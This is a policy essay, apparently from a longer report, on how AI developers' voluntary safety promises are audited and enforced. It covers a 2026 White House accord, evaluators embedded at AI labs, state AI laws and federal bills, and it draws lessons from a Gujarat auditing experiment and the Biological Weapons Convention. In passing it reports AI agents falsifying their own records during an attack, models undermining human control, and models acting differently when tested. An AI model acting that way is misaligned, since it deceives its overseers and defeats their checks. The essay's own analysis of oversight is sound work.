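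Still, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", and that view has some merit. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company hired an auditor by a certain date than whether it "prioritised research" on societal risks, as companies promised in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission would also have a fairly clear case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired one.

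By the December meeting, Anthropic and OpenAI had each named outside evaluators and linked the evaluators' work to the Accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have named any.

### Arguments over self-policing

Trump believes the companies will restrain themselves. "They understand that they have to self-police," he told reporters, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and he called the Accord "morally binding". He also sees AI as a race with China and a source of extraordinary economic growth, so he is wary of anything that might slow it down.

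Zuckerberg more modestly called the Accord "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on. A short text that six rivals sign within about a week may do more good than a strict one that half of them refuse. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later, and said they would take them even if no one required it.

Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when it is expensive. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps or had promised them before, so it will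 be hard to tell what the Accord achieves.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) focuses on the auditors. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it was judging. It might also agree to leave the worst risks out of scope, and customers could then mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of the auditors' work.

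Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter qualifications for auditors could bring it business, perhaps at the expense of small research groups that know more about frontier models. But anyone can confirm her main factual claim by reading the one-page text, which leaves "independent" undefined.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the Accord requires. On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

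Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before release, which could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and nobody can test those by prompting a chatbot. Apollo Research is an evaluator and gains from such arrangements, but the facts of the Hugging Face case support its argument.

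Anthropic let a six-person team from METR start working inside the company in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers and, in most cases, its models' architecture, because the evaluators may also work for its competitors.

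METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. These are much better terms than METR had for its investigation at OpenAI in the summer, when the company could remove almost any non-public information.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR also lacks a bank regulator's power to give orders and can only publish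 its findings.

OpenAI announced its own scheme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, examining whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, which seems right.

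Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

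OpenAI's publication terms are also stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

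In October, before the scheme began, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle it. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from the staff they meet.

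### Why it matters who picks and pays the auditor

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to be one of its embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. Accenture may meet that standard because it is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could still lose business by offending its partner.

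A rough calculation shows why this matters even for an auditor with no wish to lie. Let f be the auditor's yearly fee, n the number of years it hopes to keep the client, and r the chance that an unfavourable report costs it the client. Let s be the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and D what the auditor would then lose. An auditor that cared only about money would report honestly if

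s × D ≥ r × n × f.

Suppose the annual fee is $2 million, the auditor hopes for five more years of work, and an unfavourable report carries a 50% chance of losing the client. Honesty then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the auditor must stand to lose more than $100 million from exposure for honesty to be more profitable. Having someone other than the client choose the auditor would bring r close to zero, and having someone repeat part of the auditor's work would raise s.

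Nonprofits that use their own money avoid the fee, but they still need access to frontier models for their research, and a company can decide not to invite them back.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested both remedies. Large polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

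In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of the plants in the control group exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors chose numbers that would let the plants pass.

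Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the difference cannot be due only to honest firms ending up in the treatment group.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants, so this is a modest improvement. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate figures.

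The researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the back-checks together in the experiment, so the main comparison cannot show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result about incentives probably carries over best. The same firms were more or less truthful depending on who hired them and whether anyone checked. Many people are reassured by their belief that METR or Apollo has principled staff, and that belief may well be correct. But as AI auditing grows, companies will be able to choose from many more firms, and it would be unwise to rely on all of them being as scrupulous as METR.

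Back-checks could also work for some parts of an AI audit. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of tests, or reread a sample of transcripts without knowing the first evaluator's conclusions. This would cost much less than a complete second audit. But AI evaluators have no accepted method or legal limit for most dangerous capabilities, whereas both exist for particulate readings. METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 24 depending on how it counted cheating. If two evaluators disagreed that much about a model, nobody could conclude that either had been dishonest. A model, unlike a chimney, may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

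Random assignment would be harder here than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. Only six companies signed the Accord, and only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models in depth. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Moving evaluators every year would also waste the months they spend learning how a company works. A more practical version might have a public body appoint each evaluator for several years and pay it from a levy on developers. The company could then not choose or dismiss its evaluator, which would raise the audit from level 3 to level 4 on the six-level scale.

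The fall in pollution is the least likely result to carry over to the Accord, because the reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that could order a plant to close, while under the Accord they go to a committee of the company's own board. Honest auditors would give that committee better information, but the experiment provides no evidence that companies would act on it without pressure from a regulator.

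### How deep an audit has to go

Even a fully independent auditor can miss what a company hides. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves, given the auditor's access. In the table, the last column for levels 1 to 3 is inferred from that access.

| Assurance level | Access | Confidence | If the company sets out to deceive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
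| 1 | One system, over a few weeks, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Limited | A consistent lie would probably succeed |
| 2 | Several months, with internal documents and interviews across departments | Moderate | Contradictions between staff and documents might expose it |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to the models | High | Hard to keep up, but a determined company might manage it |
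| 4 | Continuous verification that does not depend on the company's good faith | Very high | The audit is designed to detect it |

Only level 4 is meant to withstand a company that is actively trying to deceive, and it does not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced. Apollo's four months at OpenAI resemble level 2 in length, but its restricted contact with staff removes some of the benefit. METR's broader access at Anthropic probably comes closer, if six people can cover enough of the company. The Accord does not specify a level, so a signatory could hire a firm on 31 December to spend two weeks on one model, using data it had selected itself, and still meet the deadline.

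Even an honest AI company could unknowingly give an auditor records that its agents had falsified, like some of the Hugging Face transcripts, and interviews with its staff would not reveal the falsification. The auditor would need a way to check the records, for example against logs that the agents could not alter.

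## Laws that make reporting or outside checks compulsory

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require AI developers to do much of what they used to do voluntarily, but most of these laws still depend on what developers report about themselves. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers covered by its law to hire an auditor, which companies have no legal duty to do under the White House Accord.

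Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers still write both documents themselves. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

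New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53. The table compares the three laws with the EU's AI Act. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its engrossed version, which preceded final passage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
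| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Anyone placing such a model on the EU market; stricter duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
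| What they publish or report | Safety framework, a report on each new model, confidential summaries of risks from internal use, incidents | Same, plus a filing on ownership | Same, plus a yearly audit report | Summary of training data, technical documentation on request; for systemic risk, also serious incidents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay" |
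| Who checks | No routine auditor; a state office reviews incident reports | No routine auditor; a state office reviews incident reports and can write rules | An auditor the company hires | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

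### What counts as an incident

A 72-hour deadline only helps if the law treats the event as an incident. The three state laws list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that one incident contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage
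- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

A developer whose weights were stolen would therefore not have to report the theft under the first heading until somebody was hurt. The San Francisco Public Press lists a weakened duty to report hacking among the compromises in the California law. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, developers have five days to report a theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt.

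The attack on Hugging Face triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth heading comes closest to applying, because some of the agents falsified their records, but OpenAI would have had to decide for itself that this showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach fits the list even less well. New York's deadline would probably not have shortened the 84 days OpenAI took to tell the Australian government.

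In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that companies usually want fewer rules. The change would help because unreleased models were responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack.

The public may learn little even when a developer reports an incident. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised yearly summaries instead.

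### Who checks the reports

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. New York also dropped audits from the final text of its AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

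A materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the framework, violates all three state laws unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* predicted that discovering false statements would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they raise concerns with the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The list does not include outside evaluators. Two of the employees OpenAI fired in October believe they were fired for their contact with evaluators.

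Illinois goes further by requiring an independent third party to audit each large developer's compliance every year and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed text, the auditor and developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

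The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so the audit is a compulsory version of level 3 on the six-level scale. The auditor judges whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

If a developer's documents do not settle whether it is complying, the European Commission can go to level 4 and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The voluntary US scheme for examining models before release is also at level 4, but California's binding law, SB 53, mostly provides for level 1. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 for years without an outsider testing its claims.

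Compulsory self-reports are still better than voluntary ones because they let outsiders compare companies, as King and Lenox did with chemical plants.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

In the earlier example, a company gained $100 million by breaking a promise. A single fine of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, would not deter that company even if it were certain to be caught. The attorney general could allege several violations, and bad publicity would do further harm, but it would take 100 maximum fines to match the gain.

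New York's original bill set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Those fines would also have been too small to outweigh a gain of €100 million. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, so a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. A 17% chance of that fine would outweigh the same gain.

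The state laws require smaller frontier developers to report incidents but penalize only large ones for failing to do so. A company with $400 million in revenue could hide a critical incident without risking a fine under SB 53.

### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high hacking ability from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with that level of ability, without those safeguards.

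OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model has both high hacking ability and the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It had said so in the safety report published with the model.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and there is no public sign that he has done so over this complaint. The case shows that outsiders can use compulsory publication to compare a company's framework with its conduct, as the group did with OpenAI. It also shows the weakness of enforcing a rule that the company wrote, since OpenAI gained from its own unclear drafting. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

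The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can start by requesting information from a company, and can fine the company for ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer. The threat of a fine makes it riskier for companies to falsify their self-reports, though the Commission still has to know what to ask.

State officials have also used means other than AI laws. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), says OpenAI failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

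### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

To act against a deceptive business practice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. This applies even to claims the company made voluntarily. For example, the FTC could bring a case against a developer that told customers outsiders had tested its model for hacking when nobody had.

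This works better for specific factual claims than for vague pledges. A company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind may not have deceived anyone. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

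On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry does not establish that any of these companies broke the law.

States have similar laws. In June, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, partly under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Attorney General alleged that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers (Fortune, 2026). The allegations concern a consumer product, but the same reasoning could apply to a false claim about tests for biological weapons risks.

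A company can reduce its exposure under deception law by promising less. Laws like SB 53 counteract this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

### The federal options

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The table compares the voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 with three proposals for compulsory rules.

| Option | Who examines | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
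| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order of 2 June | Government, if the developer agrees | None | Voluntary policy |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Introduced on 10 November, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | The commerce secretary can issue an emergency order | Under revision |
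| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Private draft shared with members of Congress |

Under the executive order, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. MeriTalk reports that Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer considers this inadequate. He argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Republican Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days to examine whether each covered model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

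The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's emergency power covers development and internal use as well as release. That makes it better suited to a case like Hugging Face than a pre-release review. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement, and that this is the first time it has backed a federal mandate of this kind.

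Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that a judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind to the Commerce Department. The framework behind the draft covers companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

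The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and up to 290 representatives.

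Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted her changes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on the main ideas for a law, and Trump still resists anything that could slow the industry. A federal law could pass in 2027, but not with Democratic votes alone.

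### The arguments over compulsion

The main argument for compulsion is that only a law can bind a developer that would rather not take part. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations also argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They want the government to set the safety standards, which the state laws do not do, since each company still writes its own framework. But the government would then have to set thresholds that Anthropic found ambiguous even with far more data about its own models. It could more easily start with compulsory audits and incident reports, which do not require it to know exactly when a model becomes dangerous.

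The usual objection to compulsory reporting or outside checks is cost, which is a fairly weak objection to laws with a $500 million revenue threshold. California's legislators raised their threshold to that level from $100 million. But SB 53 also states that smaller companies' models may need further legislation.

Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. OpenAI asked Congress in September for compulsory testing, incident reporting and safety checks before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The company's proposals therefore deserve a close reading, but a careful developer also has an honest reason to want rules that bind its competitors. A clause overriding stricter state laws deserves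 more suspicion than an audit requirement that exempts small firms, since such a requirement does little to shut them out.

Finding enough government experts to review models is a harder problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so 30-day reviews of the two would have overlapped. Several companies release models at this pace. Under Gottheimer's bill, an understaffed NSA would not delay releases for long, but it might let models through unexamined. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a capable testing team. Congress would have to fund a large enough one, or let private auditors do more of the work under public supervision.

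Rules also go out of date quickly, and SB 53's threshold already leaves out the computing power that models use to answer questions. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. New York can move faster because its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the original bill because it lacked "adequate specificity". Flexible rules leave companies less certain about what they must do, but that is probably acceptable when the technology changes every few months.

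The last dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws, which is known as pre-emption. Companies dislike following different rules in each state, according to the United States Studies Centre. So far the differences are modest, because New York and Illinois borrowed California's definitions, and all three states can accept equivalent federal incident reports. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, while Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on its final wording, a federal law could bind every large developer in the country but subject them to less scrutiny than Illinois will from 2028.

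## The Biological Weapons Convention, a binding ban without inspections

The international ban on biological weapons has combined a binding rule with self-reporting since 1987, much as California's SB 53 now does for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and has 189 member states, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then violated it on a huge scale for its first 17 years.

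### What the convention bans, and why it has no inspectors

The U.S. State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* contains the convention's full text and a history of the negotiations. The convention bars members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful purposes. It also bars them from having weapons or delivery systems designed to use those germs or toxins.

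The convention bans germs according to their purpose and has no list of forbidden ones. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but may not grow the same strain to fill a bomb. This approach has helped the ban keep up with science because it covers organisms nobody had thought of in 1972. But it also means that an inspector who found anthrax would have to work out what it was for.

In 1969 Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The United States agreed, arguing that chemical weapons were the harder problem. Armies had used them in modern wars and many states kept them as a deterrent, so governments would want reliable evidence that others had given theirs up. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons unilaterally that November. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, accepted a separate treaty in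 1971. The UN General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to 0. France abstained, partly because it considered the international controls inadequate.

Members that suspect a breach can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, which can investigate. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain each had a veto on the Council, so each could block an investigation of itself. No state used the complaints procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation.

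### The annual reports

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures. These reports, due by 15 April, cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publications and vaccine plants (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). In 1991 the members added a form on past weapons programmes.

Members filed 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, when about 60% of the membership took part. They had filed another 101 by mid-August 2025. Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for two decades, gives these figures in *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025).

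A state that does not file a report faces no penalty. Governments still disagree about whether reporting is voluntary or a political obligation, and some want to make it compulsory. Bhutan's delegation suggested that the main obstacle is a lack of resources. This is plausible for a small country with few officials, so a missing report is weak evidence that a state has something to hide.

A state can also file a misleading report without much risk. The convention's support unit has only a handful of staff and no power to investigate, and the public can read a report only if the state that filed it agrees. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, notes doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and finds that few people analyse them. Diplomats at the 2025 talks accepted that the reports cannot establish whether a state is complying. The reports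 are at level 1 on the six-level scale.

### The Soviet programme

In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and medicines. It made some, but it also developed biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues report that it employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, with some agents prepared for intercontinental missiles. The Ministry of Defence also ran its own laboratories.

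One of these military laboratories was in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from the laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. This was plausible, since people can catch anthrax that way, but the KGB also removed the victims' hospital records.

In March 1980 the United States asked the Soviet government what had happened and received the same explanation. Soviet doctors repeated it to American scientists in 1988. It seemed plausible to several of the Americans, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons. By then the Soviet Union was filing annual reports, which did not mention a weapons programme.

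In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described what the organisation was doing. The British and US governments raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites and became convinced that the programme was offensive, but their hosts denied it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account.

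President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the convention, and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson and a research team then went to the city and worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), they showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

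Despite Yeltsin's admission, Russia failed to account for the Soviet programme or for the weapons activities it had inherited and continued, according to an assessment quoted in the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*.

### Which checks could have caught it

The table applies the six-level scale to the Soviet case. The entries for levels 3 to 5 are judgements about checks the convention did not provide.

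| Level | What it did or could have done | Earliest useful date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Promise only | Nothing, and there was no other routine check until 1987 | None |
| 1. Self-report | Soviet reports left the programme out | 1992, after the secret was out |
| 2. Comparison with outside evidence | Sverdlovsk raised suspicions, and Pasechnik largely confirmed them | 1979 for suspicion, 1989 for strong evidence |
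| 3. Checker chosen by the state | Probably nothing, since the Soviet government would have picked someone it could control | None |
| 4. Inspection of declared sites | Might have found equipment that did not fit a site's stated purpose | 1975, if the Soviet Union had declared the right sites |
| 5. Short-notice inspection of undeclared sites | Could have investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak while the evidence was fresh | April 1979 |

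Inspections would have had their best opportunity at Sverdlovsk, where inspectors who could examine patients, autopsies and soil might have disproved the official explanation within weeks. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples that later showed victims had inhaled the spores. But this evidence would not have proved a breach by itself, because the convention allows anthrax research for defence. Inspectors would also have needed to find out how much anthrax the laboratory was producing and why.

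The 1991 visits came closest to testing inspections in this case. They show that experts can learn a lot by walking round a laboratory, even when their hosts are trying to mislead them. But Pasechnik had already told the experts where to go and what to look for. Without him, they might have seen only a large vaccine institute with some odd equipment. His former colleagues also had more than a year to prepare.

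The Soviet case therefore shows that self-reports can miss an enormous violation, though inspectors might have missed it too, because the same laboratories and fermenters can be used for both lawful and unlawful work.

The convention may still have done some good without inspections. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Guthrie points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention's effect is hard to establish, since many governments also doubted that such weapons would be useful in war.

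### The failure of the 2001 protocol

After the Soviet admission, governments tried to add the missing inspections. In 1993 a group of experts known as VEREX reported on 21 possible verification measures and concluded that some would strengthen the convention. A second body, the Ad Hoc Group, began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995.

The draft would have created an international organisation whose inspectors regularly visited declared facilities and could investigate suspicious ones. That would have put the convention at level 4, and in some cases at level 5.

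In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, said it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Concealment is easier in biology than in nuclear technology. An inspector can compare the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it, but can't track living organisms this way because they reproduce and die. A state could destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial.

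The United States also worried that visits would expose secrets. Its biotechnology companies feared that visitors would learn about valuable strains and production methods. Its biodefence laboratories feared revealing which threats they were studying, since that can reveal what a country cannot yet defend against. That September, The New York Times reported that the government had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment. Officials wanted to know how easily someone else could do the same. The project illustrated both US arguments, because it was secret biodefence work and it showed how ordinary a weapons plant might look.

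These objections were hard to address together because more thorough inspections would have been better at catching cheats but would also have exposed more secrets. A draft weak enough for companies to tolerate could therefore have been too weak to find anything.

Supporters of inspections reply that a check can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. Inspections raise p, the chance of detection in the earlier calculation about keeping promises. If one visit has a 10% chance of exposing a weapons programme, ten independent visits have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice the chance would probably be lower, because a cover story that fools one team may fool the next. But a state would also have to keep its programme small enough to hide, which would have been difficult for an organisation the size of Biopreparat.

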